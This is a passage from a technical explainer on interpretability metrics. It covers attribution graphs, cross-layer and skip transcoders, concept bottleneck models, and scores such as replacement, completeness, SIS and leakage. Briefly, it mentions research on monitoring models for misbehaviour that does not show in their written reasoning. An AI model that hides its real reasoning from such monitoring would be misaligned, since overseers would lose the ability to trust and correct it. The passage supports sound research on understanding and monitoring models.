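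Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Subtraction gives the value of e₁ on this prompt, but not how e₁ depends on the embedding. A different embedding would change both the MLP's output and the CLT's estimate, and so the error, yet the graph treats the error as a constant. Anyone tracing a path backwards must stop at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

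In other cases the readable part is informative. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads through features for the word's first letter to a feature for saying "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues produced this simplified graph by pruning the original, which typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, and grouping similar features by hand.

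The graph includes only active features, so a suppressed feature doesn't appear unless a researcher already suspects its role and adds it. In Haiku, for example, features for recognised names can suppress features for declining to answer.

### What frozen attention leaves out

The word "National" had hardly any influence in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed. The graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why the attention head attended to the source position.

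For some prompts, an attribution graph omits the main thing to explain. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it attributes the answer to the word's presence in the text. It doesn't show how the model selects the word to copy, which researchers already knew from much smaller models. Attention heads called induction heads attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy it. Here, that word is the "Sally" after the first "Aunt".

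The same problem occurs with a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked 1945. The error terms don't reveal this omission because they measure what the CLT misses in the MLPs, and they can be tiny on a prompt where attention determines the answer.

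Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to both prompts. A head's attention score, before the step that turns scores into weights, is a product of the stream at the position that receives information and the stream at the position that supplies it:

score = qᵀ W k

If q and k are each a sum of features plus an error, the score expands into one term for each pair of components, one from q and one from k. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, large terms came from features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. On the multiple-choice prompt, they came from features that marked an option as correct.

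In the expansion, errors also affect a larger share of the score than of q or k. Suppose for simplicity that q and k are single numbers and W is 1. If q is 3 from features plus 1 from error, and k is 2 from features plus 1 from error, the score is 4 × 3 = 12. The features alone contribute 3 × 2 = 6, so half of the score involves an error term, although errors make up only a quarter of q and a third of k.

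The number of routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To include attention, Kamath and colleagues therefore placed an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They had also tried alternatives, including multitoken transcoders, which Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes as combining a token-by-token encoder with attention patterns from the original heads. In those attempts, errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. The drawback of using SAEs is that effects passing through an MLP are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for small changes around one prompt.

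### One layer or many

The local replacement model works the same way if researchers train a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a CLT.

The main difference between cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders is that CLTs give shorter paths. In many models the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so a model has to keep strengthening information for later layers to pick it up. Per-layer transcoders represent this with a chain of near-identical features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to follow and have fewer places where a missing feature can break the chain. But if the original model does repeat the step in seven layers, the CLT leaves out that repetition and so may not use the same mechanism.

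CLTs are also larger than per-layer transcoders. In a model with 20 MLPs, a first-layer feature needs 20 decoder vectors and a last-layer feature needs one, so the average is about ten. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip, and training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours. In a joint replication by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, CLTs generally outperformed per-layer transcoders, though not dramatically, even with equal numbers of parameters.

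### A dense linear map beside the features

A cheaper change is to add a linear map that bypasses the features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, call the result a skip transcoder:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Near any given input, an MLP behaves roughly like a linear map that can use many directions, but a transcoder with 32 active features can vary its output along at most 32 directions. The skip map is included as an extra term because it does not have this limit.

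In Pythia 160M, a small open model, replacing the original MLP output with that of a plain transcoder raised the prediction loss by 1.23%, while a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. Both transcoders had 32 active features. The skip transcoder's features were also slightly easier to describe. When a language model used descriptions of the features to judge which passages would activate them, it was right 80.9% of the time for the skip transcoder and 78.7% for the plain one. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the skip connection does not reduce interpretability. But the test covers only the sparse features, so the skip map could do any share of the MLP's computation without lowering the score. They leave analysis of the skip map to future work.

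Judged by its parts, the skip map belongs to the opaque channel. For a model such as Gemma 3 4B, whose stream has 2,560 numbers, it would be a table of about 6.6 million weights per layer, with no units that anyone has named. Yet circuit tracing already relies on dense linear maps. The fixed matrices inside attention heads are dense too, and the method treats them as connections between nodes. The skip map can be handled likewise, because it's linear:

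W_skip x = W_skip x_known + W_skip x_error

The first term contains what earlier features and token embeddings added to the stream, and the second contains earlier errors. For a given prompt, the map's output therefore divides between the two channels according to where its input came from. This makes the contribution traceable, but it doesn't explain why the map turns one direction into another.

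The joint replication shows why the division matters. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones, but their features did not account for more of the influence in the attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues report that this is probably because the map passes errors from earlier layers forward. The map's whole output helps lower reconstruction error, but only the first term improves the graph measure.

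A dense map can also sit after the sparse units instead of beside them. The linear correction that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for their pruned neurons takes only those neurons' combined output as its input. If neuron i has activation a_i and writes along d_i, the corrected output is

W(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …) = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂) + …

apart from a constant. The map merely gives each neuron a new direction to write along, so it can be absorbed into the interpretable channel. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a skip map from the layer's input as well, the reconstruction of the MLP outputs improved but the match to the model's predictions didn't.

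### Tools and alternatives in 2026

Open-source software has made the method available outside Anthropic. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a library by Hanna, Piotrowski, Lindsey and Ameisen, lists transcoders for Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS 20B. A user can build a graph for the smallest Gemma 2 model on a free online GPU, then set features to new values and observe the effect on the output. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training the CLTs, which takes more compute.

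Training methods have also improved. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the layers of a CLT share one budget of active features, whereas an earlier version gave each layer a fixed quota. With 360 active features per token in both cases, sharing raised the replacement score by 0.04, to 0.617. This score measures how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than errors.

Attention remains harder. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among features and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained, so attention has its own opaque remainder. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains the model so that its heads make fewer connections. This makes the explanation simpler, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original. Accounting for 90% of an edge in an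 attribution graph took 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in ordinary GPT-2.

Shabalin and Piotrowski question whether researchers need transcoders. In open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, 38% to 83% of feature activations two-thirds of the way through the network came from features that closely matched a single neuron. Transcoders did better at picking out specific word pairs, which almost no single neuron represents. In practice, they advise against transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their MLP neurons on each token and now make up most of the leading open models.

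Anthropic's own team has also moved on from the aim behind circuit tracing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main goal used to be to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that doesn't show in their written reasoning. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, applies a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts that the model represents there. It has no error term because it isn't meant to reproduce the model's computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) extend the lens in *Circuits Updates*.

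## How the interpretable share is measured

Researchers mainly measure the interpretable share by counting the cases that the interpretable channel handles, comparing the sizes of the two channels' contributions, or removing the opaque channel and seeing how much the output changes. They can also use an information-based measure to estimate whether the concepts would be enough to predict the answer, even if the model doesn't use them. These measures can give very different results for the same model.

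### Coverage

Coverage measures the interpretable share of a routed hybrid as the fraction of cases that the readable model decides. In the bank example, coverage was 0.7 because rules decided seven of the ten loan applications. Only those seven applicants can get a complete, readable reason for their decision.

Coverage depends only on which channel handles each case, not on how many decisions would stay the same without the network. Suppose the bank replaces the network with a fixed answer, "reject". If the network had rejected two of its three applicants, nine of the ten decisions stay the same, so this removal test gives 0.9. If the network had approved all three, the test gives 0.7. Coverage is 0.7 in both cases.

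### Variance explained

In an additive hybrid the opaque channel contributes to every output, so there are no cases to count. The simplest alternative is to measure the size of the error term. *Cross-Layer TopK* uses the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which for one layer is

FVU = E[‖y − ŷ‖²] / E[‖y − ȳ‖²]

Here y is the true output of the layer's MLP, ŷ is the reconstruction, ȳ is the average output, and E is an average over tokens. The interpretable share is 1 − FVU.

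This measure differs from the comparison of squared lengths in the earlier additive example because it first subtracts the average output. Suppose an output is a single number, 9 on half of all tokens and 11 on the other half, and a dictionary always reconstructs it as 10, capturing the average but none of the variation. The squared error is always 1, and the squared output averages (81 + 121)/2 = 101, so comparing squared lengths gives a share of 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99. But the variance of the output is also 1, so the FVU is 1 and the share is 0.

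An average over layers can hide large differences between them. With ten active features in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had an average FVU of 27.64%, or an interpretable share of about 0.72. The FVU was between about 5% and 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. When the layers shared one budget of features instead, the average FVU fell to 27.07%, but reconstruction improved in only 27 layers and got worse in the last nine.

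Like squared length, variance explained can also give little weight to the part of an activation that later layers use.

### Shares of a logit

Measuring contributions at the output avoids some of this difficulty. In Steerling-8B, every logit is an exact sum of amounts from the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the error term. If these amounts are k, u and e, the measure that Madsen and colleagues use is

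concept contribution = (|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |e|)

They average it over predictions on held-out text. For Steerling-8B the result is 0.876.

The formula treats labelled and unlabelled concepts alike. Suppose the labelled concepts add 2 to a logit, the unlabelled concepts add 5 and the error term adds 1. Concept contribution is then 7/8 = 0.875, almost the same as Steerling-8B's overall figure of 0.876. If only the labelled concepts count as readable, the share is 2/8 = 0.25. Readers therefore can't tell from the overall figure alone how much of the model's output comes from concepts that had a label before training.

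Contributions with opposite signs create another problem. If the three amounts are 6, −5 and 1, concept contribution is (6 + 5)/(6 + 5 + 1), or about 0.92. But the logit is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2, and removing the error term cuts it to 1. Adding the concepts together before taking the absolute value would give

|6 − 5| / (|6 − 5| + |1|) = 0.5

which agrees with the removal test. That version has its own drawback, since contributions of 6 and −6 would count as nothing even though each has a large effect on the logit.

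Taking absolute values before summing the concepts' contributions also changes the share. In the first example, the labelled concepts' total of 2 might come from one concept that adds 10 and another that subtracts 8. Taking their absolute values separately would give a share of (10 + 8 + 5)/(10 + 8 + 5 + 1), or about 0.96 instead of 0.875.

A large contribution to a logit may also make no difference to the prediction, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Suppose the concepts add 4 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog", and the error term adds 1 to "cat" and nothing to "dog". For "cat", concept contribution is 4/5 = 0.8. If these are the only two words, the model gives "cat" a probability of about 73%. Without the error term the probability would be 50%, so the whole preference for "cat" comes from the opaque channel.

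Madsen and colleagues found that concept contribution tended to rise with training compute in their smaller models. A curve fitted to those models predicted 0.915 for Steerling-8B, and a fit that treated model size and training data separately predicted 0.844. The actual value was 0.876. The measure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so the rise could come from either or both.

### Credit for reducing the loss

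Many concept models mix the concepts and the side channel inside a neural network, so their outputs can't be split into a sum of the two contributions. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) introduce a measure for such models, Concept Channel Importance, along with their own model, CREAM. The measure builds on SAGE, which estimates how much each input lowers a model's loss.

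SAGE hides an input by averaging over its possible values, and it averages the benefit of revealing that input over every order in which the inputs could appear. With the concepts C as one input and the side channel Z as another, there are only two orders. The credit for the concepts is

φ(C) = ½ [(L(none) − L(C)) + (L(Z) − L(C,Z))]

where L(C) is the loss when the model has only the concepts, and so on. Swapping C and Z gives the credit for the side channel. One way to turn the two credits into a share is φ(C) / (φ(C) + φ(Z)).

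Suppose the loss is 1.0 with neither channel, 0.4 with the concepts alone, 0.2 with the side channel alone and 0.1 with both. Then φ(C) = ½(0.6 + 0.1) = 0.35 and φ(Z) = ½(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.55, so the concepts' share is about 0.39.

Now suppose either channel alone is enough to bring the loss down to 0.1. Each gets a credit of 0.45, so the share is 0.5. But removing the side channel leaves the loss at 0.1, so by that test the side channel is unnecessary. The results differ because SAGE splits the credit for overlapping information equally, while a removal test gives none of it to the removed channel.

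Some reliance on the side channel is unavoidable when the concepts can't distinguish the possible answers. In a clothing dataset that Kalampalikis and colleagues use, the concept "Tops" applies to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. If those were equally common, a model given only that concept would identify the garment correctly a third of the time. CREAM therefore has an optional side channel, with training that favours the concepts over it.

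### Paths through an attribution graph

In an attribution graph, error nodes can affect the output at many points, either directly or through the features they help to activate. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate influence along whole paths:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each edge by the total entering the same node, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1.
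3. Multiply the edges along each path and add up the paths between each pair of nodes.

If A is the matrix of edges after step 2, the matrix of total influences is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Every path to a logit starts either at a token embedding or at an error node, since only these have no inputs. For a single logit, their influences add up to 1. The replacement score is the part that starts at token embeddings:

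replacement = Σ B(logit, embedding)

The completeness score instead looks at each node's immediate inputs:

completeness = Σ w(v) c(v) / Σ w(v)

Here c(v) is the fraction of node v's input that doesn't come from error nodes, and w(v) is the influence of v on the logit.

Suppose a chain runs from a token embedding through two features to a logit, and at each of its three steps 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is the average of the three 80% shares, so it is 0.80. Replacement is the fraction of the logit's input that traces back through all three steps to the embedding rather than to an error node, which is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. With ten steps, completeness would still be 0.80, but replacement would be about 0.11.

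In the toy two-layer network, the replacement score equals the fraction of the logit that remains when the error terms are removed. The logit of 8 gets 1 directly from the layer 2 error, which is an influence of 1/8. It also gets 4 from feature B, a quarter of whose input comes from the layer 1 error, for another influence of 4/8 × 1/4 = 1/8. The replacement score is therefore 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. Running the network without its error terms gave a logit of 6, which is also 0.75 of the original. The two agree because every contribution is positive and no feature falls below its activation threshold, neither of which is true in general.

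Negative edges have the same effect here as in concept contribution. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to step 1. If a node has inputs of 6 and −5 from features and 1 from an error, its explained fraction is about 0.92 with absolute values and 6/7, or about 0.86, with the alternative.

Ameisen and colleagues list these scores for two graphs of their 18-layer model:

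| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These are the scores for one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues separately plot averages over 260 prompts and report that switching to cross-layer transcoders gave the largest improvement. Larger dictionaries also helped, with diminishing returns.

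The CLT has the higher replacement score in the example mostly because its graph has fewer steps. Completeness is nearly the same for both graphs, so the features explain about as much of each node's immediate input. If every step in a chain is equally well explained, the CLT's completeness of 0.80 and replacement score of 0.61 correspond to about 2.2 steps, while the per-layer transcoders' 0.78 and 0.37 correspond to 4. These are close to the average path lengths that Ameisen and colleagues give for another prompt, 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

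*Cross-Layer TopK* does report averages, over 100 prompts, for four ways of training a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Training method | Active features per token | Variance explained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 67.8% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 71.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 72.4% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 72.9% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

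Of the four methods, the JumpReLU version explains the least variance but comes second on both graph scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes the JumpReLU version's graph scores to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes that avoid the error nodes.

The scores also depend on the choice of prompts. *Cross-Layer TopK* kept only prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly, the token was rare and absent from the prompt, and the model was not too certain of it. So its averages describe fairly difficult predictions and aren't directly comparable with scores from another model and set of prompts.

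Scores also depend on how much of the graph a researcher keeps. After pruning, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", completeness falls as the graph gets smaller:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default settings produce the graph with 55 nodes, so a score for an unpruned graph describes more features than most readers will look at. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) computes both scores on unpruned graphs from 300 conversations. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses stricter versions from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. Those versions count only the features that someone has grouped, so they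 come closer to measuring the part a person has interpreted.

### Removing the side channel

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) of Debot and Marra compares a concept model's predictions with and without information from its side channel. In its default mode, the model predicts the side channel's content z from the input x, which gives p(z|x). In bottleneck mode, p(z) replaces p(z|x). The side channel still has some content, but it is the same for every input, so only the concepts can make the model treat two inputs differently. The score is the probability that both modes give the same answer:

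SIS = P(default answer = bottleneck answer)

If the answers agree on 600 of 1,000 test images, the estimated SIS is 0.6.

SIS compares only final answers, so it doesn't reflect changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. If removing the side channel lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer is still "cat" and the two modes agree, whereas a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer and counts as a disagreement. SIS could therefore be high for a model whose confidence depends heavily on the side channel.

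SIS can also be high when the concepts play no part in any prediction. Suppose a model gives its concepts no weight and answers "no" to 90% of inputs. In bottleneck mode, it gives the same answer to every input, and if that answer is "no", SIS is 0.9. A fair reading would require comparing the score with the agreement that a constant answer achieves.

This problem is severe in MNIST-Addition, the digit-adding task described earlier. If each of the 19 possible sums (0 to 18) is a separate yes-or-no question, answering "no" to all of them is right 18 times out of 19. Debot and Marra therefore use a stricter version of SIS for this task, which requires all 19 answers to match.

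SIS is easy to estimate because it is an average of ones and zeros. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average from n independent test cases is likely to be from the true value:

P(|estimate − SIS| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Debot and Marra give the example of an estimated SIS of 60% from 1,000 cases and state a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

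t = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. For a margin of 2 points, the inequality only limits the chance of a larger error to 90%. Guaranteeing that margin with 95% confidence would take about 4,600 cases. The same calculation works for coverage, which is also an average of ones and zeros.

### Models trained with and without a penalty

Debot and Marra used SIS to compare five designs of concept model on two tasks, CelebA and MNIST-Addition. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with attributes such as blond hair. The models predicted whether each person was male, young or attractive, using the other attributes as concepts. These concepts don't fully determine the answers, unlike those in MNIST-Addition.

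The models trained only for accuracy had low SIS scores on both CelebA and MNIST-Addition. A low score does not prove that a model needs its side channel, because on MNIST-Addition even the models with neural-network predictors scored low, although they could have solved the task without it.

With the penalty that Debot and Marra introduced to discourage this reliance, the models maximised

log p(y|c,x) + α log p(c|x) − β × D

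summed over the training examples. The first two terms favour correct answers (y) and correct concepts (c). D measures how far apart the default and bottleneck predictions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D compares probabilities, so unlike SIS it also responds to changes in confidence.

They tried 13 values of β, from 0 to 5, with three network sizes, and kept each model that no other model beat on both accuracy and SIS. The penalty raised SIS substantially. A user could then choose how much accuracy to give up for less reliance on the side channel. On MNIST-Addition, the loss of accuracy depended on how complex the predictor was.

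Two other ways of encouraging concept use had smaller effects. Debot and Marra tested both on CelebA with the Concept Residual Model, whose side channel is a list of numbers without assigned meanings. One method, which they adapted from CREAM, sets the whole side channel to zero on randomly chosen training batches. It raised SIS only as long as doing so didn't reduce accuracy. The other method trains the concept part to predict the answer by itself before the side channel adds its contribution, and it raised SIS only slightly.

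Models trained with the penalty also gained more accuracy when Debot and Marra replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. They caution that this kind of test measures something different from SIS. A model may respond strongly to corrected concepts and still get much of its information from the side channel.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the models did not all use the same kind of replacement for the side channel. Models trained with the penalty learned their own. For the others, Debot and Marra derived one from the training data, using the average list when the side channel was a list of numbers. That average may be unlike any input the model had received, so some of its changed answers could come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information. The difference in SIS may therefore reflect a better-suited replacement as well as less reliance on the side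 channel.

The Concept Memory Reasoner uses its side channel to choose one logic rule from a learned set. If averaging over the training data replaces the side channel, the model still applies one rule, but which one is uncertain. A learned replacement lets the model apply all the rules together and answer yes if any of them does, which allows more complex combinations of concepts. The choice of replacement therefore determines what the readable part can do, so SIS can differ for the same rules and concepts.

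### Running a surrogate without its error terms

For an additive surrogate, the matching test is to run the model on the reconstruction alone. One common measure is the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstruction) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal prediction loss, L_reconstruction is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the true activation, and L_ablated is the loss when an uninformative value replaces it. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the uninformative value scores 0.

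The choice of uninformative value can greatly change the result. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 10.0, the loss recovered is 6.7/7.0, or about 0.96. If using the average activation raises the loss only to 4.0, the loss recovered for the same surrogate is 0.7/1.0, or 0.70. Zero is often an unusual value that disrupts the model, which makes any reasonable reconstruction look good by comparison. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that scores its graphs using mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average.

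Paulo and colleagues avoided this choice for their skip transcoders by reporting the increase in loss directly. An increase of 0.73% can be understood without a baseline, but it isn't a share, and a small increase may only mean that the model hardly depends on the replaced component.

Another removal measure is how often the surrogate's most likely next token matches the original's. It is close to SIS because both compare answers with and without the opaque channel. For the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, this agreement was only 50%, although judging by its reconstruction error of 11.5%, the share would be nearly 0.89. Ameisen and colleagues call the agreement a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can severely damage the output. They describe the graph scores as softer.

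Shabalin and Piotrowski make a similar distinction. They class FVU and the replacement score as measures of reconstruction, because both concern how well the transcoders approximate the MLP outputs. They use "replacement" for the behaviour of the whole model, which they measure by how often it agrees with the original model on the most likely token and by how much the two models' probabilities differ. The replacement score is computed on a graph from a model that still includes its error terms, so despite its name it doesn't measure how well a replacement model performs when it runs by itself.

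### Information in the concepts

The concept completeness score, from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, measures how much of the information needed for the answer is present in the concepts. It is unrelated to the completeness of an attribution graph. As Debot and Marra write it, the score is

τ = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x)

The mutual information I(y;c) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer from knowing the concepts. The denominator of τ is the reduction from knowing both the concepts and the input. If the concepts contain everything in the input that helps predict the answer, τ is 1.

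In practice, researchers estimate τ by training a further model, q(z|c), to predict the side channel's content from the concepts. They then compare how well the concept model does with the predicted content and with the real content:

τ ≈ (H(y) + E[log p₁]) / (H(y) + E[log p₂])

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before the model has any information. The probability that the model assigns to the correct answer is p₁ with the predicted content and p₂ with the real content. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, H(y) is 1 bit. If p₁ is always 0.7 and p₂ is always 0.9, then

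τ ≈ (1 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.152) ≈ 0.57

A model can have a high τ without using its concepts. Debot and Marra return to the linear model that copies its answer from a single side-channel neuron. If the concepts completely determine the answer, they also determine the neuron's value, so τ is 1 even though the concepts have no effect on the output.

Their less obvious case is the Deep Concept Reasoner, where a neural network writes a new logic rule for each input. Suppose five concepts are all true and the rule requires all five. The model correctly answers yes, and the rule is readable. But the answer would have been the same if the network had written a rule that required only two of the concepts, or one that always answered yes. The concepts may contain all the information needed to choose a rule, so τ can be high, but nobody can tell why the network chose this one.

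Concept completeness is still useful for deciding whether to label more concepts. A low τ suggests that the list is missing concepts, so labelling more could help. A high τ with a low SIS suggests that the list is adequate and that the problem is how the model was trained or a predictor too simple to combine the concepts.

The earlier XOR model, whose score is z₁ + z₂ − 0.5, has a predictor of this simple kind. Only the two side-channel neurons enter the score, so the concepts' share, measured by size of contribution, is 0. Each neuron is active for one of the four combinations of concepts, so if these are equally common, its average value is 0.25. In bottleneck mode the score is always 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0, which gives the answer 0. That matches the default answer in two of the four cases, so SIS is 0.5. The two concepts fully determine both neurons, so concept completeness is 1.

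## How the share can rise without more being explained

A high interpretable share suggests that people understand most of what a model does. That inference depends on four premises:

1. People understand the units that the measure counts as readable.
2. The total covers the whole computation.
3. The baseline is neutral, so a surrogate that explains nothing scores close to zero.
4. Neither training nor the people reporting the number have optimised it directly.

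If a premise fails, the share can rise while the explanation stays the same or gets worse. This may happen by accident, for example because of one huge direction in a network's activations, and a corrected formula can then fix the problem. It may also happen through optimisation, because training uses any route that lowers the loss, and closing one route can open another. Or researchers may choose a definition that gives a higher number, and readers can allow for that choice only if they know about it.

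### Units that count as readable

The choice of units also has a large effect on a related measure. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest computation that a model can carry out between two points that people can read. The user of the measure decides which points count as readable. If each written token counts, the longest opaque computation is the one that produces a single token. If a model instead reasons in unreadable vectors that it feeds back into itself, the opaque computation can run through all of them.

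Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether a point qualifies. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point alone. The other is to consider what the point was trained to do. A point trained to imitate human text is more likely to be readable than one trained only to be useful.

Steerling-8B's labelled concepts do fairly well by these standards. Training matched them to labels, and Madsen and colleagues showed eight annotators lists of words associated with 34 concepts and asked how well various names fitted them. The labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. In an earlier part of the study, though, annotators judged 17% of the word lists incoherent or noisy.

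Concept contribution also counts the unlabelled concepts as readable, but they do badly on the second test. They were trained to reproduce what the labelled concepts missed, not to be meaningful to people.

The share can change even when the labelled concepts stay the same. Madsen and colleagues compressed the table of unlabelled directions to save memory. In a smaller test model, this lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to about 0.80, while benchmark results and the quality of the labelled concepts didn't change. Keeping the full table would have kept the share about 0.10 higher without making any labelled concept clearer.

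Similarly, in the final third of Steerling-8B's main training run, concept contribution rose while the labelled and unlabelled parts became much more strongly correlated. The two measures of how well the labelled concepts matched their labels changed only modestly.

### Leakage

A labelled concept can also carry information that its label doesn't describe. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, a 2025 paper on concept models, describes a model that raises the score of the correct answer, "male", by encoding the name of a basketball team in its "young" concept. Someone who reads that concept's activation as the probability of being young will misunderstand the prediction. A test that removes the side channel can't detect this leakage, because the extra information travels through the concepts. The leakage doesn't make the model less accurate either.

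Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2021. It is worst with soft concepts, whose activations can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose two bird species both have long beaks, and a model gives "long beak" an activation of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. The next stage can use that difference to tell the species apart.

One defence against leakage is to round each concept to yes or no, so that 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1. Havasi and colleagues introduced such hard concept bottlenecks in 2022. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls the restriction ad hoc and warns that the opposite approach, giving each concept a list of numbers, tends to increase leakage. Hard concepts leak less, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that they still leak. Twenty yes-or-no values have about a million combinations, and a model can encode the answer in wrong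 values.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information about the answer y that the predicted concepts ĉ add to the true concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty and adding the predicted concepts reduces it to 0.4 bits, the leakage is 0.6 bits. In practice, researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets, then compare their losses.

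To test the measure, Makonnen and colleagues generated artificial data in which they controlled how much information leaked. The estimates followed the true amount in nearly all settings, but their stability depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. A few estimates were negative, although the true amount can't be. A low estimate could therefore mean that little information leaks, or that the classifier failed to detect the leaked information.

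*CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a simpler score, which it computes for each concept and then averages:

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

This score compares how much information the true concept and the model's concept supply about the answer, but not whether they supply the same information. Suppose there are four equally likely answers, one for each combination of two yes-or-no properties, A and B. The true concept is A, but the model's concept encodes B. Each supplies 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer, so the score is ½ − ½ = 0. By the conditional measure, the leakage is 1 bit, because someone who already knows A learns B from the model's concept. Concept accuracy would reveal this complete substitution, since the prediction would match A only half the time, but a partial substitution would be harder to notice.

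A low leakage score can also mean that the model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523, and the leakiest design, ProbCBM, scored 0.1084. ECBM scored 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage, but a score computed from the concepts alone does not measure them.

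Steerling-8B's defence is to replace predicted concepts with the correct ones during part of its training. When Madsen and colleagues phased this out completely in a test model, its language ability was unaffected. But a language model rated how well the labelled concepts matched their names at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the replacement continued. Steerling-8B's later training stage also phases out the replacement, because correct labels are unavailable when the finished model is in use. None of the four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues report directly measures leakage through the labelled concepts.

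### Overlap between the channels

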